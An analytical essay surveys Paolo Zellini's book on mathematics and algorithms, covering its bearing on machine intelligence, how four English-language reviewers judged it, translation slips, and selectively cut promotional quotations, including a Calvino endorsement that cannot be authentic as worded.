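### What follows for machine intelligence

Zellini offers no thesis about machine intelligence in the Introduction, but he does say that the automatic execution of algorithms depends on abstract mathematics. For example, a computer can apply the formula for the areas I(n) in either direction without understanding it, but somebody first had to analyse the errors to learn that only the backward direction is safe. This dependence does not imply that a machine could never do the analysis itself.

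Pasquinelli connects Zellini with artificial intelligence more directly by using Zellini's work on the Agnicayana in a history of AI, though the link between altars and AI is Pasquinelli's own.

Zellini has published further books on related subjects, including *La dittatura del calcolo* ("The Dictatorship of Calculation") in 2018. In *Discreto e continuo*, according to Donghi, he argues that scientists explaining a theory should return to the motives that first led people to it, including any mythical background. Donghi reports nothing in the book about AI, but the advice fits the Introduction, since a machine can execute an algorithm without knowing why anyone wanted it.

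Neural networks offer a test of the efficiency criterion. To train one, a computer makes many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers often store numbers with few digits to save time. Suppose a weight is 1.00, the computer keeps two decimal places, and each correction adds 0.001. Ordinary rounding removes every correction, so the weight never changes. If the computer instead rounds up at random one time in ten, each correction is still wrong, since it adds either 0 or 0.01, but a thousand of them bring the weight close to the correct value of 2.

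In *Algoritmo a chi?* (December 2026), the mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci objects to calling chatbots "only an algorithm". He compares this to calling a heat engine only a set of levers, which leaves out the heat. A chatbot may need 10¹⁴ operations for one answer, but he points out that adding two enormous fractions by the rule children learn could take as many. Contucci wants a theory that explains how efficiently learning machines work and when they fail. He draws on the history of thermodynamics, not on Zellini, and he reserves "algorithm" for steps that people can follow and understand. Zellini's sense of the word requires only that a machine can carry out the steps, so it includes chatbots.

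## How English-language reviewers judged the book

Four publications reviewed the English translation between March 2020 and April 2021. Mann liked the book, with some reservations. The other three reviewers each found something to admire in it but doubted that it would suit most readers.

| Review | Reviewer | Main praise | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly, March 2020 | Unsigned | Elegant; mathematicians may enjoy it | It isn't a convincing cultural history |
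| The Spectator, March 2020 | Michael Barany, historian of mathematics | The idea that numbers give reality to what they count | The history is dated and often wrong |
| Times Higher Education, May 2020 | Tony Mann, director of the Maths Centre at the University of Greenwich | Connections between ancient and modern mathematics | A limited view of mathematics |
| Church Times, April 2021 | Andrew Davison, lecturer in theology and natural science at Cambridge | Promising leads, such as the role of mathematics in Vedic religion | No overarching project and no conclusion |

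### The complaint about "cultural history"

The anonymous reviewer for Publishers Weekly, an American book-trade magazine, called the book "elegant but frustrating". Most of the frustration was with the subtitle, *A Cultural History*. The reviewer wrote that Zellini explains how algorithms proved useful in the digital revolution but not how changes in mathematics affected the rest of culture, and that at most he shows where mathematics met philosophy. The reviewer's example is Brouwer, who thought of the mind as moving through a sequence of moments, much as a computer repeats a step, each time using the previous result.

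The Italian edition has no such subtitle. Il Libraio lists only the main title, with a synopsis about the reality of numbers that doesn't describe the book as a history. The literary agency Uklitag presents the book to English speakers as *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Humans*, also without a subtitle, and translates the same synopsis. Penguin, which owns Allen Lane, instead advertises "a brief cultural and intellectual history of mathematics". Mann quoted this description near the start of his review, then said the book's 200 pages give a rather limited view of the subject.

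Readers who bought the book for its subtitle could fairly complain that it doesn't explain how mathematics changed the world, but the English-language publishers were mainly to blame. Zellini wanted to know what makes numbers real, and he could answer that without giving such an explanation.

### Barany's criticism of the history

Barany, who teaches the history of science at the University of Edinburgh, thinks Zellini ignored almost everything that historians have learned in recent decades about numbers, calculation and algorithms. This objection would apply whatever the subtitle. He advises people to skip a book's introduction and read its endnotes to find out what kind of book it is. In Zellini's notes he found the usual works on the philosophy of mathematics, "dated references on ancient mathematics", and some Heidegger and Nietzsche. He writes that many of Zellini's historical statements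 are "simply incorrect" if taken at face value.

Barany doesn't give an example of an incorrect statement, so readers cannot check the most damaging criticism any reviewer made. The omission is understandable in a short review for a political weekly. The milder charge, that the history is dated, is plausible because Zellini favours Seidenberg's theory of ritual origins, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s. That theory is disputed, but relying on it is not a factual error.

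Mann, by contrast, praised Zellini's "wide knowledge of classical sources" and credited him with knowing genuine Vedic mathematics, as opposed to the modern quick-arithmetic methods sold under that name. Both reviewers could be right, since someone can know the Shulba Sutras well without keeping up with what historians write about them.

Barany complained that Zellini treated the sources he happened to know as representative of his whole subject. The chapter titles support this to some extent. They go from ancient India and Greece to Cantor and Dedekind, and none of them refers to Chinese or Islamic mathematics. This is a surprising gap in a book about algorithms, because the word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, who worked in Baghdad in the ninth century. Zellini may discuss him under another heading.

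Barany also writes that, apart from occasional cryptic remarks by the French philosopher Simone Weil, the book is mostly about "old and dead white men". That is an exaggeration, because the book also discusses Baudhayana and Katyayana, who lived in ancient India.

### Numbers and data

Barany calls Zellini's idea that numbers give reality to the things they count, rather than the reverse, a "creative shift in perspective". He says the reality of numbers makes no difference to most people, whose bank balances work the same either way, but he thinks Zellini's idea matters for societies that run on data. The data that organisations hold about us come from a tiny part of our experience. Algorithms turn these data into predictions and decisions, which create new realities. According to Barany, these realities can override the experience that the data were supposed to represent.

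Suppose a lender's computer scores applicants by how reliably they have repaid loans. A woman who has always paid for things out of her savings has no record of repayment, so she gets a low score and the lender refuses her. A year later she still has no record, and the lender refuses her again. The lender meant the score to measure whether she was a good risk, but its main effect has been to make her unable to borrow.

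Barany accuses Zellini of assuming that his historical sources are representative, which he finds ironic because people who build such systems often assume the same about their data. He grants that Zellini recognises the power of numbers to make realities, but advises most readers who want to understand this history to look elsewhere.

Applying Zellini's claim to data is a good idea, but it changes the claim. The woman existed before anyone scored her, and the score changed only how a lender treated her. In the ancient texts, numbers are supposed to create things or keep them in existence, which is much harder to believe.

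Zellini's demand for efficiency does not help much with data either. The lender's computer could calculate the score in a millisecond, with no rounding error, and still be wrong about the woman. Criticising the score means asking whether it describes her properly. So Barany is partly disappointed that Zellini did not write a different book. Zellini's *La dittatura del calcolo*, published in Italian two years before the review, sounds from its title closer to what Barany wanted, but Barany does not mention it.

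### The missing conclusion

Davison found the book hard going, even though he has "quite a lot of maths" behind him. He enjoyed some of the details, such as the fact that Proclus, a late Greek philosopher whom many Christian theologians now read with enthusiasm, wrote a commentary on the first book of Euclid's *Elements*. But he could not find a project that developed from chapter to chapter, and complained that the book "simply stops dead".

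The first of these complaints is too strong, since Barany found a continuous thread in the theme of growth. Davison thought the book's central subject was whether people discover or invent mathematics, and he was disappointed that Zellini did not do more with it. Only one of the nineteen chapter titles is about that question, but the mistake was natural, because Simon & Schuster opens its description of the American edition with the question and the Italian synopsis begins with a version of it.

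Davison's criticism of the ending is better founded. Zellini states a first conclusion in his Introduction, which gives readers some idea of where he is going. But they read it before they have seen the altars, the Greek paradoxes or the rounding errors, so it cannot replace a conclusion that draws this material together. The last chapter is called "Recursion and invariability", which does not sound like a summing-up. If Zellini introduces nuclear fission on the final pages, as Barany's account suggests, it is easy to see why Davison felt that the book broke off. Barany also found little synthesis in the book.

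Davison recommends three other books. *Algorithms to Live By*, by Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths, applies ideas from computer science to everyday decisions. *Life by Algorithms*, edited by Catherine Besteman and Hugh Gusterson, is a collection of mostly cautionary essays. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth are more optimistic in *The Ethical Algorithm*. These are sensible suggestions for someone curious about algorithms, but they won't help much with the question of whether the square root of 2 exists.

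A few searches found no other signed review in English. An anonymous blogger, in *the mathematics of the gods* (2020), reported trying and failing several times to get into the book, despite its "enticing chapter titles". Almost all the blogger took away was that Indian geometry grew out of the need to enlarge small squares to "agricultural size" without changing their shape. This summary is right about preserving the shape but seems to leave out the altars that were being enlarged. The blogger also wanted to know whether Euclid had built on Indian geometry or worked independently, but could not find an answer.

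Mann agreed that the book perhaps leaves readers with more questions than answers, but he meant this as praise. His judgement probably depends on what he wanted from the book, since a reader who needs help with the mathematics is more likely to want answers. He expected mathematical readers to be most interested in the later chapters, on what computation implies for the idea of number, and these raise questions that a mathematician might enjoy thinking about for years. His own questions about rounding and the Monster group are of this kind.

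Some of the difficulty may come from the translation. Mann thought it generally good but noticed that the translators sometimes got mathematical terms wrong. For example, the chapter titles include the phrase "crisis of fundamentals", where the usual English term is "foundational crisis". Penguin's description of the book also refers to "Mesopotamian calculus", which presumably means calculation, because calculus dates from the seventeenth century.

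None of the four reviews appears with a reply from Zellini, though he may have answered his critics elsewhere.

### The promotional quotations

The Australian bookshop Abbey's shortens a quotation from Barany on its page for the book, which makes his criticism of the book's narrowness look like praise for its range. It quotes him as writing that the book "concerns not just the algorithms but the philosophy, history and mathematics", and replaces the words "of old and dead white men" with an ellipsis. Barany was playing on the title to complain that the algorithms are not the only thing in the book that belongs to men.

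The same ellipsis replaces about 180 more words, including the whole paragraph in which Barany calls many of Zellini's historical statements incorrect. The quotation resumes where he grants that Zellini understands the power of numbers to make realities, and ends just before he tells most readers to look elsewhere.

It is unclear who made the cut. The Nile, a bookseller in New Zealand, lists the same paperback with a quotation from Mann and none from Barany. The quotation from Mann also combines separate phrases from his review. For instance, he called the connections Zellini draws "insightful and thought-provoking", but in the quotation those words describe the whole book. The quotation also omits his reservations, but Mann liked the book, so it is only a little more favorable than his review.

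The most impressive endorsement, from Italo Calvino, is for Zellini's earlier book, *A Brief History of Infinity*. On Penguin's author page for Zellini, Calvino calls it one of the most important books "of the twentieth or twenty-first centuries". Simon & Schuster prints a longer version, in which he also calls it one of the finest books ever published. Calvino died on 19 September 1985, according to a library record for his *Six Memos for the Next Millennium* (1988), so he could not have compared it with any twenty-first-century book.

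Calvino wrote about Zellini's *A Brief History of Infinity* in the lecture on exactitude in *Lezioni americane*, the Italian text of the lectures translated as *Six Memos*. He says that he had meant to talk about exactness but keeps drifting towards the infinite. When he tries to limit a subject, he divides it into ever smaller parts until he feels dizzy at "the detail of the detail of the detail". He calls Zellini's book the one he has most "read, reread and pondered" among Italian books of recent years. He describes how Zellini begins with Jorge Luis Borges's attack on infinity as a concept that corrupts all the others, and ends by turning the vastness of the infinite into the density of the infinitely small.

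This is high praise from a great novelist, and it is more interesting than the advertisement because it explains what he got from the book. But he was talking about his own reading and comparing the book with other recent Italian ones. Part of the English wording could come from something else he wrote or said. Someone else almost certainly added the reference to the twenty-first century.

Calvino's endorsement still influenced some reviewers. Mann, who counts Calvino among his literary heroes, says he came to *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men* with high expectations because of Calvino's remark about the finest books ever published. The blogger who gave up on the book also mentions Calvino's praise and is thinking of trying the earlier book instead.
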